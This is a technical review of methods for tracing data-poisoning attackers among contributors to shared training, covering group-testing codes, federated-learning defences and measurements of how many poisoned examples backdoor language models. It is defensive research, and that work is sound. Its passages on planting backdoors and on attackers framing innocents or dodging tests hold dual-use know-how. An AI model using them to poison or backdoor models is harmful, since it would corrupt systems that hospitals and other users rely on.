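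Two choices may have made the backdoors easier to implant. Qiao and colleagues poisoned 5% of each attacker's images, a value they chose after trying 1% to 10% by hand, and they report results only for that setting. They also took each training batch of 128 images from a single contributor, so an attacker's batches contained about six poisoned images each. If they had shuffled the data of eleven contributors together, one attacker's poisoned images would have averaged less than one per batch.

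### A decoder that weighs explanations

To allow for ordinary mistakes by clean models, the decoder of Qiao and colleagues calculates how probable the observed labels would be under each possible explanation. An explanation consists of a set of attackers x, the label t that they want, and the true label l. Its weight is

p(x, y, t, l) = Q(|x|) / C(n, |x|) × f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ,

where y is the list of labels that the m models gave, and |x| is the number of attackers in x.

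The factor Q(|x|) is the prior probability that there are |x| attackers, and dividing it by C(n, |x|) splits it equally among all sets of that size. The experiments gave equal probability to zero, one, two and three attackers. With 16 contributors there are 16 possible sole attackers, 120 pairs and 560 trios, so any particular contributor starts out 7.5 times as likely to be the sole attacker as any particular pair is to be the only two attackers. This prior biases the decoder toward explanations with few attackers.

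Each factor fᵢ is the probability of model i's label. For a model with no attackers, it is Pᵢ(yᵢ | l), the probability that the model gives label yᵢ to a clean image whose true label is l. These probabilities form the model's confusion matrix, which Qiao and colleagues estimated from 5,000 of the 10,000 test images. They used the other 5,000 to test the decoder.

For a model with at least one attacker,

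fᵢ = S·[yᵢ = t] + (1 − S)·Pᵢ(yᵢ | l),

where the bracket is 1 if the model gave the attackers' label and 0 otherwise. S is the probability that a backdoor works when the model meets its trigger, which the experiments set to 0.99. If the backdoor fails, the decoder assumes that the model behaves like a clean one.

To identify the attackers, the decoder sums the weights over all t and l for each set x, then picks the set with the largest total. To recover the true label, it must also allow for the possibility of no attack, which requires another prior, A, the probability that an input carries a trigger. The experiments used A = 0.5.

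### Five labels against one

Consider the earlier design with four contributors, W, X, Y and Z, and six models, each trained on a different pair. Suppose that every model labels 95% of clean X-rays correctly, and that an attack is equally likely to involve one or two contributors. Models 1 to 5 answer "healthy" and model 6 answers "pneumonia". There are two main explanations:

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the six answers | Product |
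|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, healthy patient, model 6 is mistaken | 1/2 × 1/2 | 0.95⁵ × 0.05 = 0.039 | 0.0097 |
| W and X attack, patient has pneumonia | 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/4 | 0.9905⁵ × 0.95 = 0.906 | 0.0094 |

The 1/12 is the prior for this pair, and the 1/4 accounts for the choice of true label and target label. The 0.9905 is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.05. The two products are almost equal, so the decoder can't determine whether the patient is ill. If the models were 99% accurate, the attack would be about four times as likely as the mistake.

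A single attacker is much easier to recognise. If W acts alone, models 1 to 3 output "healthy" and models 4 to 6 output "pneumonia". Without an attack, this pattern would require three models to make the same mistake at once, which is about 240 times less likely than an attack by W.

The factor of 240 assumes that clean models make mistakes independently. That is optimistic, because an ambiguous X-ray may mislead several models, particularly when they share training data. It also depends on A. If only one input in a thousand carried a trigger, "no attack" would be about four times as likely as an attack by W, even with the three-to-three split.

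The step that identifies attackers does not use A and assumes that an attack has occurred. In the five-to-one case, it would assign a probability of about 87% to W and X even if model 6 had just made a mistake. An operator should therefore have some other reason to think an input carries a trigger before accusing anyone.

### How often the decoder named the right contributors

Qiao and colleagues tested two tracking codes. The one-attacker code trains every model on at least 11 of the 16 contributors. The two-attacker code requires only four contributors per model. The table gives the average numbers of attackers found and innocents accused, with standard deviations over ten runs:

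| Dataset | Attackers | One-attacker code: found | One-attacker code: innocents accused | Two-attacker code: found | Two-attacker code: innocents accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.00 |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.29 ± 0.42 | 0.71 ± 0.42 | 1.99 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.00 |
| MNIST | 3 | 0.27 ± 0.39 | 0.73 ± 0.39 | 2.68 ± 0.94 | 0.31 ± 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.83 ± 0.21 | 0.38 ± 0.36 |
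| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.18 ± 0.24 | 0.82 ± 0.24 | 1.72 ± 0.36 | 0.26 ± 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.20 ± 0.40 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 2.36 ± 0.56 | 0.36 ± 0.34 |

The one-attacker code almost always found the attacker when there was only one. With two or three attackers, the decoder still named one contributor on average, but the contributors it named were innocent 71% to 82% of the time. This was little better than naming one of the 16 contributors at random, which would be wrong 88% of the time with two attackers and 81% with three.

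A one-attacker code can fail with two attackers because it guarantees only that no two contributors have the same column. The columns of two attackers can still combine into the column of an innocent contributor. In the earlier design based on binary numbers, hospitals 4 (0100) and 8 (1000) together corrupt exactly the models trained on data from hospital 12 (1100). The decoder selects a single attacker over a pair when both fit the results, so it would wrongly identify hospital 12 as the attacker.

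More suspicious images might not correct such a mistake. The result of 0.20 ± 0.40 on CIFAR-10 with three attackers is what one would expect if the decoder was right on nearly every image in two of the ten runs and wrong on nearly every image in the other eight. The outcome seems to have depended mainly on which contributors were attackers. If the decoder identified the same innocent hospital as an attacker a hundred times, an operator might take the repetition as confirmation.

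The two-attacker code did much better against two attackers. It found an average of nearly two on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it found an average of 1.72 and wrongly flagged 0.26 innocent contributors, so about one in eight of the contributors it flagged was innocent, and it missed about one attacker in seven.

That extra protection made the code worse at finding a single attacker on CIFAR-10. On average, it identified 0.83 attackers and wrongly flagged 0.38 innocent contributors, compared with 0.97 and 0.03 for the one-attacker code, so almost a third of the contributors it flagged were innocent. This is probably because its models can be trained on as little as a quarter of the data, so they make more ordinary mistakes. On MNIST, where a small amount of data is enough to learn the task, the two codes performed about equally well.

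The code designed for two attackers still found most of them when there were three, averaging 2.68 on MNIST with 0.31 false accusations. The results were uneven, though. Both averages are consistent with nine nearly perfect runs and one in which the decoder accused three innocents and found no attackers. The nine-model design for twelve hospitals fails similarly, identifying some groups of three attackers perfectly and confusing others.

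Codes built only for correction or voting were poor at tracking attackers. Qiao and colleagues tested six such codes with 12 contributors. With one, two and three attackers, the decoder found an average of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 attackers and accused 0.8, 1.1 and 1.2 innocent contributors. About 20% to 30% of its accusations were correct, compared with 8% to 25% for accusing contributors at random. Several of these codes assign identical columns to groups of contributors, so no decoder can tell the members of a group apart.

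The tracking table has no row for inputs without a trigger, so it does not give the rate of false accusations when nobody has attacked. The attackers also did not try to exploit the codes. Two attackers who knew the one-attacker code and could choose their places in it might combine their columns to frame a particular innocent contributor. A two-attacker code prevents this if the OR rule holds, but attackers could still vary the amount of poison so that the backdoor worked in only some of the models trained on their data.

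### Accuracy when contributors have different data

The tracking runs used evenly distributed data, so each contributor had a similar mix of the ten classes. For correction, Qiao and colleagues also tried uneven mixes, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions. They set its parameter α, which controls how even the mixes are, to 10, 1 and 0.1, and averaged the accuracy over five runs. At α = 10 the contributors have fairly similar mixes, while at α = 0.1 most of a contributor's images usually belong to a few classes.

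The experiments compared the correction codes with non-overlapping groups and with random groups of the same size. Non-overlapping groups generally had the lowest accuracy on clean images, because each model was trained on data from few contributors. The gap grew as the data became more uneven. This is expected, since a model trained on data from two or three contributors at α = 0.1 may have had hardly any examples of some digits, making its votes on them unreliable.

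The correction codes kept more of the data in each model and performed best under attack, as long as there were fewer attackers than the code was built for. The code for four attackers worked against up to three, while the code for two reliably handled only one, as the six-model example suggests. Random groups did worse than the designed codes even with the same decoder, and the gap was larger when each model used half the contributors than when it used a third. With majority voting instead of the decoder, random groups did poorly once each model's share of contributors exceeded the 1/(2k + 1) limit.

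The decoder slightly reduced accuracy on clean images because it misclassified some of them as attacks. A hospital using it would occasionally get a wrong diagnosis on an ordinary X-ray that a plain vote would have diagnosed correctly.

How well tracking works on uneven data is unknown, but it is probably harder. Suppose a model has seen few sevens and labels 90% of them as ones. If attackers want a seven labelled as a one, their backdoor raises the probability of that answer only from 0.9 to 0.999, so the answer is almost no evidence of an attack. In a model that makes this mistake only 0.5% of the time, the same answer would be about 200 times as likely with a backdoor as without one. The decoder has information about which models are unreliable on which classes, but it still has less evidence of an attack. Data from hospitals with different kinds of patients would be more like this example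 than like the even split in the tracking runs.

### Coded subsets or one model per contributor

The correction code for four attackers uses 15 models for 12 contributors, three more than training one per contributor would, but each model is trained on data from four contributors instead of one. The code for two attackers is the earlier six-model design for 12 hospitals.

Counting arguments give the smallest tracking codes that meet the experiment's requirements. In the one-attacker code, every contributor must be left out of at least one model, and no two contributors can be left out of exactly the same set of models. With five models, at most five contributors could be left out of just one, and the other eleven would each have to be left out of at least two, for a total of at least 27 omissions. But each model must use at least 11 of the 16 contributors, so five models allow at most 25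 omissions. The code therefore needs at least six models, and six are enough.

For two attackers, there are 136 possible guilty sets of one or two contributors. Each set must produce a different pattern of corrupted models, and no pattern can be the complement of another. Eight models give only 128 complementary pairs of patterns, so at least nine models are necessary. Twelve are enough, because eleven can be arranged so that each contributor's data is used in three models and no two contributors share more than one, and the twelfth can be trained on everyone's data.

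Training a separate model on each contributor's data would take 16 models, or 17 with one trained on everyone's data. Coding can reduce the number of models, but not the total amount of training. Six models, each trained on data from 11 contributors, together process about four times as much data as the 16 separate models. Qiao and colleagues suggest using many models that need less computation, or sharing part of the computation between models.

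Separate models may also be able to use more of the other contributors' data. Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, train one model per contributor on that contributor's labelled images and everyone else's images without labels. The other models are still trained on images containing an attacker's grey square, but not on the false label "healthy". The models then vote, or a more elaborate method combines their answers.

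Under attack, this system classified 97.1% of MNIST images and 93.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 9.8% and 12.3% for an ordinary model trained on all the data. On clean data, it was slightly worse than the ordinary model on MNIST (97.6% against 99.0%) but better on CIFAR-10 (93.4% against 87.3%). Using fewer labels is unlikely to explain that improvement, so it probably comes from the different training method, which makes it hard to judge how much accuracy is lost by training separate models.

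Dawson and colleagues chose not to try to identify attackers, though their design would make it easy in principle. Only the attacker's own model learns the false labels, so finding the model that gives the wrong answer identifies the attacker. The design requires every contributor to share its images, even if it keeps its labels private, and hospitals often cannot do this.

### Tests since 2021

No one appears to have published a replication of the 2021 experiment or tried these codes on larger models, language models or more than 16 contributors. The evidence that such codes can track attackers in trained classifiers therefore comes from two codes and two small image datasets.

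Later researchers have taken other approaches. In a doctoral thesis at New York University, Anqi Zhang traces errors to training data with a method that needs on the order of k log N evaluations if only k of the N data sources matter. Jia and colleagues trace attackers by their influence on a wrong answer and report near-perfect detection in all their federated experiments. On CIFAR-10, their full method accused no honest contributors, while a version that used only the suspicious input accused more than 10% of them, or at least eight.

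The work most similar to the 2021 experiment is by Xhemrishi and colleagues, who also use overlapping groups and a group testing decoder. Their groups consist of contributors to a single federated model, and the server tests each group's combined updates instead of training a separate model for each group.

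## Experiments with federated learning, where the server sees only group totals

In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, the operator held all the data. In federated learning, the server may see only the combined update of each group it tests, so each row of the assignment matrix represents a group instead of a separately trained model.

### How secure aggregation hides an attacker

Someone who sees a single hospital's update can sometimes reconstruct images from its training data. Secure aggregation protocols prevent this by revealing only the sum of the updates. *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Pejó, Tótth and Biczók, 2020) describes the basic method, in which each pair of contributors agrees on random noise that one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the noise cancels in the sum.

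Suppose the true updates to one parameter are 4 from A, 1 from B and −2 from C. A and B agree on the number 30, A and C on 12, and B and C on 45:

| Contributor | True update | Noise | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +30 + 12 | 46 |
| B | 1 | −30 + 45 | 16 |
| C | −2 | −12 − 45 | −59 |
| Total | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The server gets the correct total of 3 but can't recover any single update, which also protects an attacker. If C sent a poisoned update of −200, the total would be −195, and the server couldn't tell which of the three was responsible. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) points out that secure aggregation makes many defences harder to use because they inspect individual updates.

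The protocol also takes time and bandwidth. In simulated training on brain recordings, *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) found that the overhead of a basic version rose substantially with the number of contributors. A version that guards against participants who break the protocol needed extra signatures and consistency checks.

### What overlapping totals reveal

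FedGT, a method by Xhemrishi and colleagues, runs secure aggregation separately within each of several overlapping groups of clients. This falls between ordinary federated learning, where each client is its own group and the server sees every update, and full secure aggregation, where all clients form one group and the server can't tell which of them is an attacker.

Overlapping groups can reveal more than their size suggests, because the server can add and subtract totals. Suppose the twelve hospitals used the nine-model design from earlier, with a group of four in place of each model. Hospital A is in groups 1, 2 and 3, and B is in groups 4, 5 and 6. Each of the nine hospitals D to L is in exactly one of the first three groups and one of the next three. If the server adds the first three totals and subtracts the next three, the updates from those nine hospitals cancel, leaving three times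 the difference between A's update and B's.

Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that overlapping groups give the same privacy as secure aggregation among r contributors, where r is the smallest number of contributors left in any combination of group totals that doesn't cancel completely. The nine-model design has r = 2, although every group has four members. The proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, though it may try to learn about the data.

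Their main experiments divide 15 contributors into eight groups of four, using a matrix from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. They do not print the matrix, but in the code's standard cyclic form, group 1 contains contributors 1, 2, 4 and 8, group 2 contains 2, 3, 5 and 9, and so on up to group 8, with 8, 9, 11 and 15. Subtracting group 2's total from group 1's leaves six contributors, and no combination of totals leaves fewer than four, so r = 4.

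This follows because, in this code, the XOR of any one or more rows has at least four 1s. Suppose some weighted combination of totals cancelled all but three or fewer contributors. Because the matrix contains only whole numbers, the weights could also be chosen to be whole numbers, and dividing out their common factors would make at least one of them odd. The XOR of the rows with odd weights has a 1 only where the combination has an odd entry, so it would have at most three 1s, which is impossible.

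### From group totals to a list of suspects

The server needs a small set of correctly labelled validation images, 100 in the experiments. It tests the groups in four steps:

1. Measure how well each group's combined model does on the validation images. For an attack on one class, the measure is recall, the share of that class that the model recognises.
2. Reduce the relevant weights in each model's last layer to a single number, their first principal component, which captures the direction in which the groups differ most.
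3. Sort the groups into clusters using these two numbers.
4. Declare the cluster with the best average performance clean and all the other clusters attacked.

The method relies on an observation by Xhemrishi and colleagues that groups with equal numbers of attackers tend to end up close together. Because of the last step, at least one group always tests clean, even if all eight contain attackers. The server also has to know which class is under attack, and Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest monitoring the recall of every class to find out.

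Next, the server estimates the number of attackers. It counts the clean groups and picks the number of attackers, from zero to five, that makes this count most likely if attackers are placed at random. If the estimate is zero, it flags nobody.

Otherwise, a decoder calculates how likely each contributor is to be an attacker. There are 32,768 possible sets of attackers among 15 contributors, but only 256 patterns of corrupted groups. The decoder therefore goes through the contributors one at a time and updates the probability of each pattern, depending on whether that contributor is honest. It then compares the patterns with the test results, assuming each result has a 5% chance of being wrong. Each extra group doubles the number of patterns, so Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest approximate decoders for much larger systems.

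They try two rules for turning these probabilities into accusations:

- The count rule (FedGT-n̂ₘ in the paper) accuses as many contributors as the estimated number of attackers, starting with the most suspicious.
- The threshold rule (FedGT-Δ) accuses a contributor unless the test results are sufficiently more likely if that contributor is honest. The required ratio is greater than 1, so the burden of proof is on the contributor. The server sets the ratio by simulation before training, treating a missed attacker and a false accusation as equally bad.

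### Fifteen contributors and up to five attackers

The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ISIC2019, a set of about 23,000 photographs of skin lesions. Xhemrishi and colleagues split the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images evenly at random among contributors. For ISIC2019, they grouped the images by the imaging system that took them and then kept halving the largest group until there were 15 groups, so contributors had different amounts and kinds of data.

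The attackers relabelled all their images of one class as another (ones as sevens, horses as deer, or melanomas as harmless moles) and did not use triggers. Attack success is the share of test images of the first class that the final model puts in the second. The model makes a few such mistakes even without an attack.

The server ran the group test only once, in the first round for MNIST and the fifth for the other datasets, and then removed the contributors it had flagged as malicious. The test was wrong for 5.4% of groups on MNIST, 9.2% on CIFAR-10 and 19.5% on ISIC2019.

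Xhemrishi and colleagues compare FedGT with training in which the server already knows the attackers and excludes them. They also compare it with RFA, a defence that replaces the average update with an approximate geometric median, which outliers affect less. RFA works under secure aggregation but identifies nobody. Here are the CIFAR-10 results, with attack success first and overall accuracy second, in per cent:

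| Attackers | No defence | Geometric median | Count rule | Threshold rule | Attackers known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 / 81.7 | 3.9 / 81.9 | 4.1 / 81.5 | 4.3 / 81.2 | 4.1 / 81.7 |
| 1 | 5.7 / 81.5 | 5.4 / 81.7 | 4.8 / 81.1 | 4.4 / 80.4 | 3.4 / 81.7 |
| 3 | 17.6 / 80.1 | 11.1 / 81.0 | 4.3 / 80.8 | 4.9 / 79.0 | 3.6 / 81.1 |
| 5 | 38.4 / 78.1 | 25.2 / 79.7 | 18.6 / 79.5 | 5.3 / 76.5 | 3.7 / 80.5 |

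With five attackers, the threshold rule almost eliminated the attack, but it evidently removed honest contributors too, because the model's overall accuracy was lower than with no defense (76.5% against 78.1%). The count rule preserved more accuracy but probably missed some attackers, since attack success was still 18.6%. With three attackers, the count rule gave both higher accuracy and lower attack success than the threshold rule.

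On MNIST the attack was weak even without a defence, with five attackers achieving 3.2% success. Success fell to 1.5% under the count rule and 0.07% under the threshold rule.

Xhemrishi and colleagues also tested attackers who changed every label to the next class to damage the model generally. This attack is easier to detect, and the test was wrong for only 2% to 5% of groups. With five such attackers on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 49.1% without a defence, 71.7% with the count rule, 76.8% with the threshold rule and 78.5% with the geometric median. The geometric median works well here because the honest updates resemble one another and the poisoned ones differ clearly from them.

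A larger test used 30 contributors, six of them attackers, in 12 overlapping groups of six. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for both kinds of attack, the threshold rule performed nearly as well as training with the attackers' identities known. It also did better than the geometric median against the relabelling attack.

Testing in only one round limits the extra communication. With a suitable protocol, the group-testing round needs about twice the communication of an ordinary secure round with 15 contributors, while RFA needs about three times as much in every round. But an attacker who knew when the test would happen could send an honest update in that round and poison the rest. Xhemrishi and colleagues mostly exclude this by assuming that attackers poison their data before training and then follow the protocol, which they consider realistic for banks or hospitals. They also tested attackers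 who chose new false labels every round, and FedGT still worked fairly well, but those attackers did not send honest updates in any round.

### Why eight groups are too few

Some mistakes would remain even if every group test were right. By the (k + 1)² theorem, a 2-disjunct matrix with fewer groups than contributors needs at least nine groups. A matrix with eight groups for 15 contributors therefore cannot be 2-disjunct. It cannot be separable up to 3 either, so at least two different sets of at most three attackers must produce identical results.

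Knowing the exact number of attackers wouldn't solve this. There are 455 ways to choose three attackers from 15 contributors, but eight groups can produce only 256 patterns of test results. If all trios are equally likely, no decoder can identify the right one more than 56% of the time.

The error table of Xhemrishi and colleagues shows the effect. It gives half the sum of two numbers, the missed attackers and the falsely accused contributors, each divided by 15. Multiplying by 30 gives the average number of contributors that the threshold rule misjudged:

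| Attackers | Best possible chance of naming exactly the right set | Contributors misjudged, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 56% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 19% | 4.2 |
| 5 | 9% | 4.5 |

The middle column is the counting bound. The last column hardly changes when the error rate p in the table rises from 1% to 20%, and for one attacker it stays at zero. If 20% of the test results had been wrong, most runs would have contained at least one wrong result, and some would have led to mistakes. The calculation therefore seems to use perfect tests, in which case the errors come from the groups and the decision rule.

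An operator who accused nobody would misjudge every attacker. The threshold rule misjudges slightly more contributors than that when there are four attackers, and slightly fewer when there are five. However, accusing nobody leaves every attacker in place, while the CIFAR-10 results suggest that the threshold rule removes nearly all of them, along with several honest contributors.

The count rule can lead the server to accuse an innocent contributor even when there is only one attacker. In the cyclic form of the matrix, contributor 8 is in groups 1, 5, 7 and 8, and contributors 1, 12, 14 and 15 are each in only one group, which is one of those four. If contributor 8 attacks alone and every test is right, four groups are clean. Only 7% of single attackers would produce four clean groups, compared with 37% of pairs and 23% of trios, so the server estimates that there are two attackers. It accuses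 contributor 8 and one of the four innocent contributors it cannot clear.

The limits are even tighter for 30 contributors in 12 groups, where there are 593,775 possible sets of six attackers and only 4,096 patterns, so no decoder could name exactly the right six more than 0.7% of the time. The good results with 30 contributors therefore show that a model can recover without an accurate list of attackers. An operator who wants to do more than leave the accused out of the model needs stronger evidence.

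### Honest contributors with unusual data

The group test assumes that honest contributors behave alike, which was not true of the skin images. Here are the ISIC2019 results in the same format. Accuracy is the average recall over all the classes, so rare lesions count as much as common ones:

| Attackers | No defence | Geometric median | Count rule | Threshold rule | Attackers known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
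| 0 | 25.9 / 63.3 | 21.7 / 65.0 | 16.1 / 62.9 | 15.9 / 60.7 | 25.0 / 63.8 |
| 3 | 30.5 / 61.9 | 29.3 / 62.6 | 18.7 / 62.9 | 19.1 / 58.5 | 21.3 / 62.2 |
| 5 | 38.7 / 60.3 | 38.5 / 61.7 | 22.7 / 61.4 | 17.7 / 54.9 | 20.0 / 61.0 |

The first row shows that FedGT was removing honest contributors. There were no attackers, yet the share of melanomas that the model misclassified as moles fell from about 25% to 16%. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that some contributors' unpoisoned data biased the model towards certain labels, and that removing those contributors helped.

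Excluding a clinic whose data makes the model worse at recognising melanomas may be reasonable if the aim is to recognise them, but it is a false accusation if the aim is to find out who tampered with the data. The exclusion can also make the model worse for other patients. With five attackers, the threshold rule's accuracy was 54.9%, more than five points lower than without any defence.

Averaged over all the runs with relabelled classes, the threshold rule misjudged about 3.2 of the 15 contributors on MNIST, 4.1 on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 on ISIC2019. The count rule misjudged about 2.5 on each dataset. It limits its errors by never accusing more contributors than the estimated number of attackers. Xhemrishi and colleagues recommend giving false accusations more weight when contributors' data differs, but they weighted false accusations and missed attackers equally throughout to avoid relying on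 prior knowledge.

They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with uneven data, and both rules fell further behind training with known attackers, especially when there were three or five attackers. They conclude that such data needs a different group test. A better matrix would not help much if an honest clinic's data made every group it joined look attacked.

Seeing every update doesn't prevent false accusations either. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* that existing detectors often mistake many honest contributors for attackers, even with full access to every contributor's model. One version of their own method tests each model on synthetic data and accuses everyone whose loss is not below the median, which is about half the contributors, however few attackers there are. The other version looks for clusters of similar losses instead.

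### Changing the groups every round

FedGT fixes its groups in advance and tests them once. Many federated systems already form a new group each round by selecting contributors at random. Pejó and colleagues showed that a server can use these changing groups to rank contributors, even though secure aggregation hides each contributor's update.

Their method, Quality Inference, measures how much each round improves the model on a test set and then applies three rules:

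- If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, everyone in it gains a point.
- In the same case, everyone in the previous round loses a point.
- If a round makes the model worse, everyone in it loses a point.

A harmful contributor takes part in more bad rounds than the others, so its score should gradually fall behind. Pejó and colleagues tested this with one attacker who reversed the direction of its updates. They ran 100 rounds on each combination of two image datasets and two types of network:

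| Contributors | Selected each round | Rounds per contributor, on average | Attacker's score below the honest average by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 40 | 23 to 27 points |
| 25 | 5 | 20 | 4 to 19 points |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 to 6 points |

In the largest setting, an honest contributor shares on average only about one of its ten rounds with the attacker, so elimination would almost always find the attacker if the tests were perfect. But each round is a very noisy test, because training naturally speeds up and slows down. Quality Inference also only ranks contributors, so the operator still has to decide how low a score justifies an accusation.

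Contributors who sent empty updates to get the model without helping to train it were harder to find. When two of the 25 contributors did this, those two scored slightly better than the honest ones in one of the four combinations.

Pejó and colleagues present their result mainly as a privacy leak, because an honest hospital might not want others to know that its data is poor. They suggest hiding who took part in each round, or having every participant join every round. Either measure would also stop the server from tracing an attacker this way.

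*SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) divides 150 contributors into new groups of three each round, and the server sees only each group's total. If a group's update lowers the model's accuracy by more than a set margin, all three members lose a point. If it raises accuracy by more than the margin, they gain one. The server expels anyone whose score falls too far.

In their main experiments, 37 contributors were attackers who sent bad updates every round. An honest contributor therefore had a 44% chance of sharing a group with at least one attacker in any given round, before the server expelled anyone. Over many rounds, though, the attackers' scores should fall faster. The table shows how many of the 113 honest contributors the server wrongly expelled:

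| Negative score needed for expulsion | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The server found at least 95% of the attackers at every setting. Waiting for more evidence protected honest contributors without letting many attackers go undetected, though the attackers stayed in the system longer. This is a better trade-off than changing the threshold in a fixed design, because each round adds new groups, up to 1,500 over 30 rounds.

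The result depends on attackers poisoning every round, since one who poisoned only occasionally could regain points in between. Zhao and colleagues also found that the server expelled more honest contributors when their data was very uneven, because regrouping cannot clear a contributor whose data keeps lowering the group's score.

### Scoring contributors without forming groups

FedGT and Quality Inference both have drawbacks for a small network of hospitals. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, who include researchers from both projects, object in *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (2026) that FedGT's groups give contributors fewer others to hide among. Quality Inference doesn't work if every hospital takes part in every round. A 2025 method called *Detect & Score* combines the two approaches.

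Jaramillo Velez and colleagues keep full secure aggregation and have the contributors take the measurements. Each hospital knows its own update, so it can subtract it from the joint model and test the result. It can also apply its update alone to the previous model and test that. It then reports a number that is high if the joint model does better without its update and if the update does badly alone.

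In the version designed to resist cheating, a contributor's score depends on the sum of everyone else's reports. An attacker who reports honestly gets the lowest score, because the high number it reports counts towards every score except its own. In tests with nine contributors, one of whom had relabelled its data, the attacker got the lowest score almost as often as with a method that uses far more resources and needs every individual update.

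The tests assumed that the attacker reported its measurements truthfully. A contributor can't change the sum used for its own score, but by reporting a lower number it reduces every other contributor's sum by the same amount. An attacker could therefore move out of last place in the ranking and put an honest hospital there instead. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that contributors can lower one another's scores this way, and suggest checking for unusual reports or replacing the sum with a median.

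## Measurements of whether one attacker is enough to corrupt a model

Under the OR rule, one attacker corrupts every model trained on its data, and a model trained without any attacker's data never misbehaves. Several research groups have measured how much poisoned data it takes to create a backdoor, mostly in language models. Their results show when each part of the rule is likely to hold, although none of them used an assignment matrix.

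### The number of poisoned examples matters more than their share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models learned from proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

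They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and a given number of poisoned examples had about the same effect regardless of dataset size. In one experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the backdoor reached an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size.

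This supports the OR rule for a single attacker. An attacker supplies the same poisoned examples to every model that includes it. If the backdoor's success depends on how many poisoned examples there are, it should work in all of those models or in none, whether each model also includes three honest hospitals or eleven. That makes it less likely that hospital C's backdoor would work in three small models but fail in the tenth model, which is trained on everyone's data. It also suggests that the operator can increase the row weight without hiding a lone attacker.

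The argument assumes that the operator trains every model in the same way. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate to a sixteenth, so that each training step moved the model less, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The order of the data also matters, because in runs where all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean training afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely. An operator should therefore shuffle the contributors' data together and use the same learning rate and number of passes over the data for every model. If every model took the same number of steps, those with more contributors would train on each poisoned example fewer times.

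### When honest data strengthens the poison

Honest data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a small digit classifier on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. When they put the patch on digits they had not poisoned, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4, without the patch, to the fine-tuning data raised this to 60.5%. The backdoor worked on the digits 0 to 4 with or without the extra data.

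Language models showed a larger effect. In one experiment, 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect, but they produced the unwanted behaviour in 72% of responses to the trigger when the training data also included 100,000 clean examples of the same task.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that this happens because the task and the trigger always appear together in the poisoned data. The model can attribute the new behaviour to either, and it tends to choose the task. Clean examples of the same task show that the task is not the cause. They describe the effect with a simple formula,

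L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where L is the strength of the backdoor on a scale from 0 to 1, n_p is the number of poisoned examples, and n_c is the number of clean ones. The factor q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger.

Suppose that twelve hospitals each supply 5,000 examples of the same kind (q = 1), and that one hospital poisons all of its examples. With the values that Clarke and colleagues use for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives:

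| Hospitals in the model, including the attacker | Strength of the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.75 |

Training a separate model for each hospital, otherwise the simplest way to find an attacker, could therefore miss the attacker. Models trained on data from four hospitals would behave much like the model trained on everyone's data. The independence assumption of Qiao and colleagues fails in the first row, because a backdoor that works in the full model does not work in a model trained only on the attacker's data. The risk is smaller if the attacker poisons only some of its data, as the hospital with the grey squares does, because its clean images then provide the contrast.

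This effect has limits. With 100,000 clean examples, one of the language models still needed about 500 poisoned ones. Adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again once a training batch contained less than one poisoned example on average. Qiao and colleagues avoided this problem by taking each batch from a single contributor.

### Poison divided among several contributors

If the total number of poisoned examples decides whether a backdoor works, it should make little difference who supplied them. Several attackers could then supply enough poisoned examples together even if none supplies enough alone. Souly and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest it could happen, because 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor and 100 were not.

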